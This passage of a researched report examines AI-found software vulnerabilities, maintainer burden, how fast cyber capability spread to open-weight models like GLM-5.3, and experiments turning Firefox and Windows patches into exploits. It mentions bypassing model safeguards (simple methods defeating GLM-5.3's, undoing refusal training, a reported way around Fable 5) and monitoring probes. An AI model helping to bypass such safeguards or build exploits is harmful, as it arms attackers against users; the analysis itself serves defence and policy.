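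Ptacek accepted nearly all of Anthropic's premises but was gloomier about the remedy. He worried least about browsers and phones, which are maintained by experts and update themselves. But some neglected devices, such as printers, can't be patched unless someone drives to them and presses a button, so a finished patch may never reach them.

HD Moore, who created the hacking toolkit Metasploit and later founded the security company runZero, called Ptacek's essay "a great writeup" in *social @ 2026-03-30* (2026). One LWN commenter objected that Ptacek had asserted his conclusion without evidence, and that a conversation with someone at Anthropic wasn't the best way to get objective data. Ptacek had relied heavily on Nicholas Carlini, who described the search process to him. According to Ptacek, almost all of the reports that survived a second check by Claude were right. That partly answers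 the question about false alarms, but the claim is second-hand, comes from the company whose work was in dispute, and doesn't cover the reports that the check rejected.

Ptacek also asked veteran vulnerability researchers about his forecast, and none disagreed with its direction. An old friend at a large vendor thought that layers of protection would still make exploits hard to write after vulnerabilities became easy to find. The researcher Ptacek considers the smartest he knows expected agents to produce working exploits for almost everything, but only as variations on documented methods. Many techniques have never been written down, and it was unclear whether a model could work them out. Both replies concern how soon attackers could use the vulnerabilities they found. Ptacek chose whom to ask, so the researchers' agreement may not represent the field.

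### Tired maintainers

Bressers accepted that AI could find vulnerabilities and thought this would make life worse for the people who have to fix them. He called Anthropic's remark about the 90-day window "a bag of snakes", because 90 days is already less time than many organisations need. He wrote that most open-source projects run close to burnout, and that many were banning AI-generated contributions because so many of them were bad.

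Even if every report were correct, a sudden influx would create an enormous amount of work, because security patches are harder to write than ordinary ones and cause more anguish. Users would then have to deal with the resulting updates. Bressers didn't believe anyone could handle hundreds of open-source security updates every week, even with an unlimited budget for AI.

In a post on 10 February, Bressers wrote that reporting a single vulnerability can take days or weeks. The finder needs to reproduce the problem reliably, explain it and ideally write a patch, then contact the project through its preferred channel and discuss the patch with its developers. Even at one working day each, 500 vulnerabilities would keep one person busy for about two years. An AI tool that finds hundreds of vulnerabilities is impressive, he wrote, but "the actually impressive part is if they are coordinating the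 findings".

By that standard, Anthropic had made a fair start with its checked reports and patches, but other people using the same model could skip those steps.

Daniel Stenberg's experience at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, shows that both worthless and correct vulnerability reports can burden a project. Curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February, after receiving many worthless ones. In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) wrote on 12 February that fewer reports were arriving but some were still slop. He didn't mention Anthropic. That week the project also confirmed a report of a mistake more than two decades old. By 3 April, in a comment that Willison reposted, Stenberg described a "plain security report tsunami". He said there was less slop and many of the reports were good, but he was spending hours on them every day. Bressers had predicted in early February that correct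 reports would be exhausting too.

This burden depends on the size of the project, and a volunteer who maintains a small library alone has nobody to share it with. Kroah-Hartman said "For the kernel, we can handle it", because its team is large and widely distributed. Tarreau and his colleagues had brought in more maintainers to help. Tarreau found the work tiring but better than dealing with slop, because "you feel like you're not working for nothing".

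Bressers didn't think the situation was hopeless. He expected projects to ban the people who sent slop, and careful researchers to help with patches and be patient with overworked maintainers. He compared the situation with the early days of fuzzing, when he sometimes gave up on testing a library because there were too many crashes to handle. Fuzzing eventually got better, and he thought AI probably would too, though it would take years.

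He denies Anthropic's unstated premise that maintainers and users can patch much faster than they do now. His objection does not affect Anthropic's claims about discovery. If he is right, more urgent calls for speed will mostly add to the strain unless somebody also supplies people or money.

### Who writes the patches?

Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Futurum, agreed in *Claude Found 500 Zero-Days. Who Patches Them Before Attackers Arrive?* (2026) that defenders' time to act was running out. He thought Anthropic had understated the problem with the 90-day disclosure custom, which he didn't expect to survive. But he accused companies that sell AI security tools of "automating the wrong end of the problem". Futurum advises many technology companies, including some he discusses, and Ashley says he holds no shares in any of them.

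Ashley based his case on the Theory of Constraints, which the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt developed for factories. The slowest step in a process limits its output, so speeding up any other step only moves the backlog. Suppose a project receives five vulnerability reports a week and can patch five. If AI raises the number of reports to 50, the project still patches five, and its queue grows by 45 every week. Ashley wanted vendors to speed up triage, patch testing and patch installation instead.

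He went too far in writing that discovery "was never the constraint". Some of the bugs Claude found had sat in public code for decades because nobody had noticed them, and a maintainer can't patch an unknown bug. A longer list of bugs also helps a project that can't fix them all, provided somebody can pick out the five worst of the 50. His argument is therefore strongest on triage, because without it the extra reports could bury the ones that matter.

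The shortage he described continued. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629.

Kroah-Hartman had also tried using AI to write patches, with what he called "a really stupid prompt". The model returned 60 problems in the kernel, each with a patch. About two thirds of the patches were right, and the rest were wrong but still pointed to a relatively real problem. The good ones needed tidying, better descriptions and work to fit them into the kernel. This is useful to an expert who can tell which third to discard, but it would be risky for a maintainer who is too busy to check.

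Dragos Ruiu, who runs security conferences, was the most optimistic. He argued on the SecWest site on 11 April that patches are slow because people have to understand unfamiliar code, and that AI helps them do this faster. A fix may need only ten lines, but understanding what it might break takes days. He wanted organisations to use AI for triage, drafting tests and explaining a change to everyone who has to approve it, with people checking the results.

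Ruiu's example was a report about an escape from a virtual machine, which he and a set of AI agents investigated for a customer in a few hours. He estimated that the work would have taken weeks without them, though he had to correct several of their mistakes. The job was also to check a report, not to install a patch across a large company. Still, he was one of the few respondents who argued that people can patch faster, while most simply assumed or denied it.

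Underhill (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, instead suggested relying less on patches. He accepted Anthropic's findings without questioning them and recommended controls that work even when a vulnerability is unpatched, such as programming languages that prevent memory errors, and sandboxes, which limit what an attacker can reach after taking over a risky component. He also advised organisations to first patch the vulnerabilities that attackers could reach in their systems. His site, eSecurity Planet, earns money from advertisers and from links to security products, but the measures he recommended are standard and don't require a particular product.

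### Is it really a race?

Graham had called the situation a race between defenders and attackers, and Nolan wrote that AI could tip the advantage towards "whoever acts fastest". Few people disputed this view directly, but several described circumstances that don't fit it well.

Developers can examine their own code before they release it, when most attackers haven't seen it. In the Hacker News thread on Ptacek's essay (2026), a user called stavros asked why he wouldn't just run the models on his software and patch what they found until they found nothing more. Tarreau suspected that people were already reporting kernel bugs faster than developers were writing new ones. If so, the reports come from a backlog built up over decades, and their number will fall as it shrinks. He expected a "huge mess" for a few years and better software afterwards.

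On this view, software has a large but finite number of bugs, and defenders' position improves with each one they remove. But a stronger model may find bugs that the last one missed, so projects need to repeat the search as models improve.

Henri Sivonen, a Firefox developer, objected on LWN that many projects won't do the cleaning at all. Some developers refuse to use AI, and small projects may have no time to set it up. Attackers will use it regardless, so the users of those projects will suffer. Another commenter replied that criminal organisations and governments could already find such vulnerabilities. A third answered that most people aren't targets of intelligence agencies, but "Everyone is targetted by credit card thieves and botnet operators". (A botnet is a network of hijacked machines.)

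Describing the problem as a "race" tends to hide a danger raised in this exchange. The most capable attackers may gain little from AI, while a much larger number of ordinary criminals can now do what only the most capable could do before. A small project that nobody bothered to attack can become a target even if its code and habits stay the same.

Carlini and colleagues had warned that blocking suspicious requests as a safeguard would hinder some legitimate research. One Hacker News user complained that the blocks might stop him from examining his own software, while attackers would put more effort into getting around them. Bressers thought that keeping such AI capabilities from attackers was probably impossible, because other companies sold similar models and open-weight models were becoming good.

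*Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, a post on Schneier on Security, argues that defenders gain the advantage if AI can also help people write reliable patches, test them and install them quickly. That is a better test than speed alone, because without such help attackers can still exploit flaws before patches are installed.

These commentators questioned Anthropic's premise that defenders have a temporary head start, and with it the idea that a short burst of effort would determine the outcome, though none denied that attackers would use AI. A well-staffed project with a self-updating product may stay ahead of attackers even if it starts late, while a device that can't be patched may remain vulnerable no matter how quickly everyone else moves.

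### Where the critics agreed with Anthropic

Almost everyone who discussed the 90-day window expected it to change, but they disagreed about how. Bressers remarked that many organisations already need more than 90 days, which suggests a longer window. Tarreau expected such private periods to disappear because he saw no point in hiding something that others could find instantly. He added that patches prepared in secret usually need a second version because too few people have tested the first. Another LWN commenter had advised a struggling security team to keep only the most serious reports private and publish the rest before a patch existed, so that more people could help. Tarreau worried most about speed and Bressers about volume, while Carlini and colleagues had mentioned both without saying which mattered more.

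Even people who disliked the announcement approved of having humans check the findings. In the Hacker News thread on Anthropic's post, one user was glad that people had validated the vulnerabilities and written patches, and wished only that the company had linked to them. Another thought the main danger from AI was still a flood of false reports, and considered the checking an important protection. Justin Cappos, a professor who helped design a US government contest for AI security tools, said in NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that such tools had done better than expected, but called many AI-generated reports "a lot of junk".

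Anthropic had also said that small volunteer teams needed help, and the maintainers agreed. Kroah-Hartman's own project could cope, but he asked for help on behalf of "all the open source projects".

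## Will attackers gain the same abilities and find the same vulnerabilities?

In February 2026 Anthropic expected attackers to use AI to search for vulnerabilities and to find some of the same ones as defenders. Few of its critics disputed this, but either prediction could be wrong even if the other is right. Attackers might take years to get a comparable model. Or they might get one soon but find different vulnerabilities, in which case patching the ones Claude had found would do little to stop them.

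### How the ability spreads

The easiest way for an attacker to get a capable model is to open an account and get around the safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The campaign ran through Anthropic's service, so the company could see it, ban the accounts and build better detectors.

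Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on a private machine, where the developer can't monitor it, ban a user or take it back. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that users with the parameters can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

A rival company or a state can also build its own model, perhaps without aiming to make it good at hacking. Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that the company did not train it specifically for security work, and that its skill came from general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working autonomously. Every leading developer is pursuing those improvements,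 so other companies' models were likely to become similarly good at hacking.

Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview on some security skills, but not yet on writing exploits. AISI counted both models, which date from April, among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites skeptics who thought the two were level on a range of benchmarks. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write exploits for 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview gained full control through 21 of them, with occasional human hints, and GPT-5.5 through two.

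### Attempts to slow it down

Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 to everyone and tried to catch misuse as it happened. The red team's February post described activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal state while it writes an answer, and raised the possibility of blocking traffic that looked malicious. Probes have an advantage over filters that read only the user's words, because users can disguise their wording. But a search for vulnerabilities looks much the same whether the person plans to patch or exploit them, so blocking also hinders honest researchers. Anthropic now adjusts the safeguards for security professionals who apply and qualify.

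OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-5.3-Codex rely more on checking who the user is. This avoids guessing at intentions from a single request, but the checks are slow, and a volunteer with no employer or track record may find it hard to qualify.

Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview, withholding it from general release because of a jump in its ability to write exploits. Opus 4.6 had earlier tried several hundred times to exploit vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox and succeeded twice. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits, although the test left out some of the browser's usual layers of protection. They also ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit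 in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

These results bear on a doubt that one of Ptacek's contacts raised in March about whether a model could work out methods that nobody had written down. Anthropic later quoted Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, on a plan that Lee and another expert had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out without any public information on the method. This is one case, but it suggests that undocumented methods are a weaker barrier than the contact had hoped.

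Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of selling it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the members, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic supplied $100 million in credits and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. The credits mattered because the model cost $25 per million input tokens, five times the starting price of Opus 4.6.

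Carlini and colleagues thought that language models would eventually help defenders more than attackers, as fuzzers had. In the short term, they thought attackers might gain more "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models". They wanted the most important systems to be safer before similar models became broadly available. This explained the defenders' head start much more clearly than Anthropic had in February. Selected defenders had a model that attackers lacked, and they would lose that advantage when attackers got an equivalent.

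### How long did the head start last?

The ability that prompted the February warning took a little over four months to reach open-weight models. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, and the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had tested Opus 4.6 before its release, judged the two models similar in cyber ability in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

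AISI agreed, with a qualification. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. On simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. It gave less weight to the network results because it had fewer networks than tasks.

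131 days is short compared with the time it takes to patch software. A maintainer who received a report on 5 February and needed the full 90 days would have released the patch on 6 May, leaving users 41 days to install it before anyone could download GLM-5.2. The open model was also cheaper on tasks that both models always solved. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

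Forecasts for Mythos Preview could be compared with the outcome. Anthropic expected models of that class to be widely available in six to twelve months, according to jixiaxue 知识库's *衡量大语言模型开发漏洞利用的能力* (2026), a Chinese summary of a post the company published in May. In June the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

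In July the forecast of six to twelve months still looked reasonable. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a new model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, which was about to release its parameters. Kimi K3 did not gain full control through any of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities, while the best models did so through an average of 20. It did complete a 32-step attack on an undefended, simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

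In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai had trained the model for cybersecurity work by letting it practise in controlled environments, and that it held back the parameters for two weeks. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

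On that measure, the head start from Project Glasswing lasted a little under five months. The equivalent model came about three months after Anthropic's May forecast, roughly half the shortest time the company had predicted.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but outside evaluations give some support to most of what it said about GLM-5.3's abilities. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks. The model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled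 tests, researchers say* (2026).

In Z.ai's own comparison, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But Fable 5 passes risky security requests to a safer model, which may have lowered its score.

Irregular's result is consistent with Anthropic's. GLM-5.3 roughly caught up with the best model of April, but by autumn the best closed models had improved further. Defenders who use the newest models can therefore keep finding vulnerabilities that attackers' models miss. Their advantage on any particular vulnerability lasts only until attackers have a model good enough to find it.

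### Is a delay of a few months worth having?

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals need help with many ordinary tasks, from breaking in to spreading through a victim's network, and are seldom held up by a single difficult one such as writing exploits. He thought a private model that is fairly good at all of these tasks could change their business even if it is well behind Mythos Preview.

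Events in June gave his argument some support. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a guarded version of its restricted model Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to disable both models worldwide, citing a reported way around the safeguards and concerns about foreign access. GLM-5.2 came out four days after the order, and no American agency could switch it off. SecureWorld's *Alert: China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* claims more than CAISI's tests support, since they found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6. Even so, for a time defenders could not use Fable 5, while anyone could download GLM-5.2, a capable model with few restrictions.

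Z.ai objected that restricted access was unfair. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that it believes open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them. A small project outside Glasswing did benefit less from the delay than Microsoft did. Carlini and colleagues had advised such projects to start with public models, and thought many could find hundreds of vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 or its competitors.

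Delaying attackers' access to these abilities helps defenders even if the delay is temporary. AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time", in which defenders with the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Any vulnerability they remove during those months will already be gone when the open model comes out. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in this time.

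But maintainers still have to patch the vulnerabilities that defenders find. As far as Anthropic knew, most of the vulnerabilities it had reported to open-source projects were still unpatched in early November. If defenders use their head start mostly to find vulnerabilities, users remain exposed to anyone who finds the same ones. The delay gained by restricting the model was worth having, but much of its value depended on how quickly maintainers patched their software, and the restriction did not speed them up.

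Z.ai also seems to have seen some value in waiting. It gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners two weeks before publishing the parameters under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change the model. A finished Firefox patch typically waits longer than that for its release, so the delay can't have allowed much patching.

After the release, Z.ai's safeguards did little to delay attackers further. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and report that the same methods failed against Claude. They concede that the model can also help defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at writing exploits, a condition nobody can enforce on a downloaded copy.

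### What have attackers done with it?

So far, the evidence that attackers are using these abilities is weaker than the evidence that models have them. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. His finding does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no record with its developer, and investigators may be unable to tell whether a model helped with a break-in, or which one.

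The research company VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general, according to CyberScoop. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Patrick Garrity, who wrote the study, concluded that AI was so far more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find vulnerabilities first.

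The study lessens the fear that vulnerabilities defenders find with AI would lead to a wave of attacks. It can't show much about the vulnerabilities attackers find, because attackers don't publish them or credit the model. It also ends in June, before the release of GLM-5.3.

Google's threat analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), they conclude that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. But they didn't see a flood of new zero-days, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). They thought attackers might find it easier to use AI on patches and published descriptions than to search for unknown vulnerabilities. That would make economic sense,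 since Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to get working exploits from published Firefox patches for about $1,000 each.

Attackers now have models that can search for unknown vulnerabilities, but they may have little reason to search while so many users are slow to install patches. If users installed them faster, searching would become relatively more attractive.

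### Will they find the same vulnerabilities?

Before AI, researchers disagreed about how often two people find the same vulnerability. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept secret, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such vulnerabilities in a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly from browsers and Android phones, and estimated 15% to 20% a year.

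The two studies sampled different kinds of vulnerabilities. A group that keeps exploits for years prefers vulnerabilities that others are unlikely to notice, while public records include many that are easy to find in widely examined software. Both figures were always subject to change, and they now serve mainly as a baseline.

A simple formula shows why the rate matters. Suppose other people find a given vulnerability at a constant average rate of r times a year, and T is the time in years that it stays unpatched. The chance that at least one of them finds it in that time is

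1 − exp(−rT)

The part exp(−rT) is the chance that nobody does. It shrinks by the same proportion with every extra day, much as the chance of getting only heads shrinks with every coin toss. Ninety days is about 0.25 of a year, so at r = 0.1 the result is 1 − exp(−0.025), or about 2%. The table also shows a rate twenty times higher and what both rates would mean for 500 vulnerabilities. The rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

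| Illustrative rate | Chance of rediscovery in 90 days | Chance in 30 days | Expected number out of 500, 90 days and 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 a year | 2% | 1% | 12 and 4 |
| r = 2 a year | 39% | 15% | 195 and 76 |

Patching in 30 days instead of 90 prevents about eight rediscoveries among the 500 vulnerabilities at the low rediscovery rate, and about 119 at the high rate. Slow patching was therefore a tolerable risk when rediscovery was rare, but it becomes a serious one if AI makes rediscovery common. T runs until the user installs the patch, not just until the maintainer releases it.

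The formula also includes rediscoveries by other defenders, who would report the vulnerability. If the total rate were 2 rediscoveries a year and attackers made only a tenth of them, the attackers' rate would be 0.2 a year, and the chance that one of them found a given vulnerability in 90 days would be about 5%.

The weakest part of the formula is its assumption that the rediscovery rate is constant. Herr and his co-authors found that other people rediscovered 20% of the Android vulnerabilities within 90 days but only slightly more than 21% within 120 days. A constant rate would have given about 26%. This is probably because some vulnerabilities are easy to find, so several people find them quickly, while others stay hidden for years. The rate can also jump when a new model comes out. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in the OpenBSD operating system, in a search that took about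 a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total. The vulnerability's age shows that people were unlikely to find it, but doesn't help predict how soon another model will.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that the rate was rising. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as a reason for shorter deadlines. The company wrote that a vulnerability one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another". Tarreau's independent account of duplicate reports on the Linux kernel's security list supports this, but both sources concern people who report what they find. Attackers with similar models would presumably find many of the same vulnerabilities, though they might search different software.

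The best recent measurement, in *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), compares the vulnerabilities that Google's AI system BigSleep and its fuzzer Fuzzilli found in Chrome's JavaScript engine over six months. BigSleep found 45 and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. This way of counting tends to understate the overlap, perhaps because a vulnerability that one tool finds may be patched before the other finds it. In dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, Groß estimated an overlap nearer 60%.

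Either figure is high enough to make rediscovery a practical concern, but too low for defenders to assume they have found everything an attacker will. Two similar language models might overlap more than a language model and a fuzzer do. But the overlap alone can't supply the missing r, a yearly rate that also depends on how many attackers are searching and how often. Anthropic could probably make a better estimate, since maintainers can tell it which of its reports repeat one they already had, but its November announcement gives no figure.

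## How soon can a published patch be turned into an attack?

Attackers can use a published patch to write an exploit, so users are safe only if they install the patch before someone does. For years, anyone who installed patches within a week or two could reasonably expect to be in time. In June 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit from a Firefox patch in just under an hour.

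### Why it used to take weeks

A patch shows where a mistake was, but attackers still have a lot to work out. They first have to find the security patch, which may be among hundreds of ordinary changes. Then they need to understand what the old code did wrong and find an input that triggers the mistake, which gives them a proof of concept. After that, they have to turn the crash into control, which browsers and operating systems have layers of protection meant to prevent. With closed software such as Windows, they have to do this without the source code.

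Few people had the skills to turn a patch into an attack, and even they often needed weeks. Xiao and colleagues, who ran the June experiment, cite a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, an incident-response company now owned by Google, in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a vulnerability in equipment that companies use for remote access, appeared about two weeks after the patch. WannaCry's 59 days are a less useful comparison because the worm's makers used an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency and didn't have to work from the patch.

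The delay was not guaranteed, since the other nine vulnerabilities in Mandiant's analysis took less than a month to exploit. A company that needed three weeks to install its patches was taking a risk, but more often than not it patched in time.

### The Firefox experiment

Xiao and colleagues gave six Claude models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages and is where attacks on browsers most often start. The researchers chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads updates by itself and needs only a restart to apply them. If attackers can outpace Firefox's updates, they can probably outpace those of most other software.

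All the patches had been public for at least 90 days, so the researchers were simulating the start of the patch gap. Each model received the changed lines, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating and two test builds of the engine, one with the mistake and one without. The models had no internet access. The researchers removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written for each mistake, which could have revealed the answer.

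A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old build but not the patched one. With three attempts at each of the 18 patches, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a proof of concept that counted for two, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview had its first after about 12 minutes and 13 within 40 minutes, but the last took roughly three hours.

The researchers then asked for exploits that could read a secret from a file the engine is supposed to block access to. Each exploit again had to work on the old build but not the patched one. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour, including the time for the proof of concept, and had eight after roughly 12 hours. Mozilla published the patch behind that first exploit 18 days before releasing it to users in Firefox 148. An attacker who had the model and started immediately would have had a working exploit for more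 than two weeks before ordinary users could install the patch.

Opus 4.8 wrote two exploits, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the other two models wrote none. The weaker models were also less reliable. When the researchers gave three models 50 attempts at each of the 18 patches, Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept every time for seven patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

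Opus 4.6, the model behind Anthropic's February warning, produced only one exploit, compared with Mythos Preview's eight. The difference was about as large in a broader test. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 patched vulnerabilities in open-source projects, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Models start with a proof of concept and have two hours to take control, with some of the usual protections switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times with the intended vulnerability, and Opus 4.6 15 times. Cheng and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, concede that February's strongest models "could only barely develop exploits" even in simulations with most defences disabled.

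Anthropic's February warning went beyond what its public models could then do to well-defended software. Claude could already exploit a famous, easy vulnerability like the one at Equifax, but it could seldom turn a fresh browser patch into an attack. Even one exploit from 18 patches is useful to an attacker, who can ignore the 17 failures. Two months after the warning, the company announced a model that could turn fresh browser patches into attacks.

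### The Windows experiment

The second half of the study was harder, because the models had to work from compiled program files. It covered 21 Windows kernel vulnerabilities from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended, so they couldn't have remembered an exploit. Each model got what an attacker would have on the day of the patch, including the old and new files, an automatic comparison of the two, and Microsoft's short public description. It could test its attempts on a live copy of Windows Server 2025.

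Mythos Preview crashed the old version for 18 of the 21 vulnerabilities. The first crash took 31 minutes, and all 18 took less than six hours and cost about $2,200 in computing. Opus 4.8 crashed it for 15 vulnerabilities, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 for 13 each.

Next the models had to start as an ordinary user and gain full control of the machine. Mythos Preview wrote eight different exploits that did this, for a total of $15,700, or a little under $2,000 each. None of the other models tested on Windows wrote one, although Opus 4.8 came close several times. The researchers rebuilt each exploit and ran it on a fresh machine to confirm that it worked and that the model hadn't cheated.

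These results cast some doubt on how organisations choose what to patch first. Microsoft publishes an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each vulnerability, and it had put 14 of the 21 in its two lowest categories. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 13 of the 14 and took full control through one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Most of those 13 may never become more than crashes. But the estimates assume a human attacker with limited time, so an administrator who installs low-rated patches last is relying on that assumption.

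Mythos Preview turned eight of the 18 Firefox patches into exploits in half a day, and it also produced exploits from eight of the 21 Windows patches. These results fall short of Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that one person with no special expertise can turn a month's worth of patches into exploits in an afternoon. An attacker could expect to get at least one exploit from a monthly batch, but couldn't count on exploiting any particular patch.

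### What a week's delay costs

Xiao and colleagues compare these times with the Windows Autopatch schedule, which offers a patch to 90% of machines by day 7 and forces a restart on day 11. A machine is exposed to an exploit from the day attackers have it working until the day the machine installs the patch, or not at all if it installs the patch first.

| Exploit ready on | Exposure if installed on day 7 | Installed on day 11 | Installed on day 30 |
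|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 6 days | 10 days | 29 days |
| Day 14, as with Citrix Bleed | None | None | 16 days |
| Day 30 | None | None | None |

Day 1 allows more time than Mythos Preview needed, since it did the work in hours. Xiao and colleagues write that all eight Windows exploits would have been ready before any machine on the Autopatch schedule had the patch. That is probably a little too strong, because a rollout that reaches 90% of machines in a week must reach some of them in the first few days. The conclusion is right for the machines at the end of the rollout. In an organisation with 10,000 computers, about 1,000 would still not have been offered the patch at the end of day 7.

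The table also shows why installing patches faster matters more than it used to. When exploits took 30 days to develop, an organisation that started installing patches on day 3 instead of day 11 was no safer from attacks developed from the patch. If exploits take one day, the same change cuts its exposure from ten days to two.

### What a real attack would still need

A working exploit is only one part of an attack, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Attackers must also find machines that lack the patch, get the exploit to them and avoid detection. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run a program on the machine, so an attacker would first need another way to get access.

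The Firefox exploits have a similar limit. The researchers tested the JavaScript engine by itself, but the complete browser confines web pages to keep an attacker who has taken over the engine from reaching the rest of the computer. Breaking out usually takes a second vulnerability. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) suggests that this barrier is also weakening. The security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to help combine three Chrome bugs into an attack that could run code on Windows. It took six days, much longer than an hour but less time than many organisations need to install a patch.

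The setup also made the models' task easier in some ways. The researchers had already picked out the security patches, so the models didn't have to search for them among ordinary changes. The published times are the best of three attempts on each vulnerability, and an attacker would have to pay for all three.

Anthropic also switched off its safeguards for the study, and in June only a small group of selected defenders could use Mythos Preview, so there was good reason to doubt that criminals could do the same. But by the autumn, Lee had turned Firefox patches into exploits with the freely downloadable GLM-5.3, so that reason no longer held.

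Anthropic ran the study on its own models and had an interest in impressive results. The academic benchmarks provide a partial check. Researchers outside the company built ExploitBench and verified the results and transcripts of the Claude runs. Mythos Preview scored 21 of 41 on ExploitBench, which is roughly comparable to its results on Firefox and Windows.

### How quickly do attackers exploit vulnerabilities?

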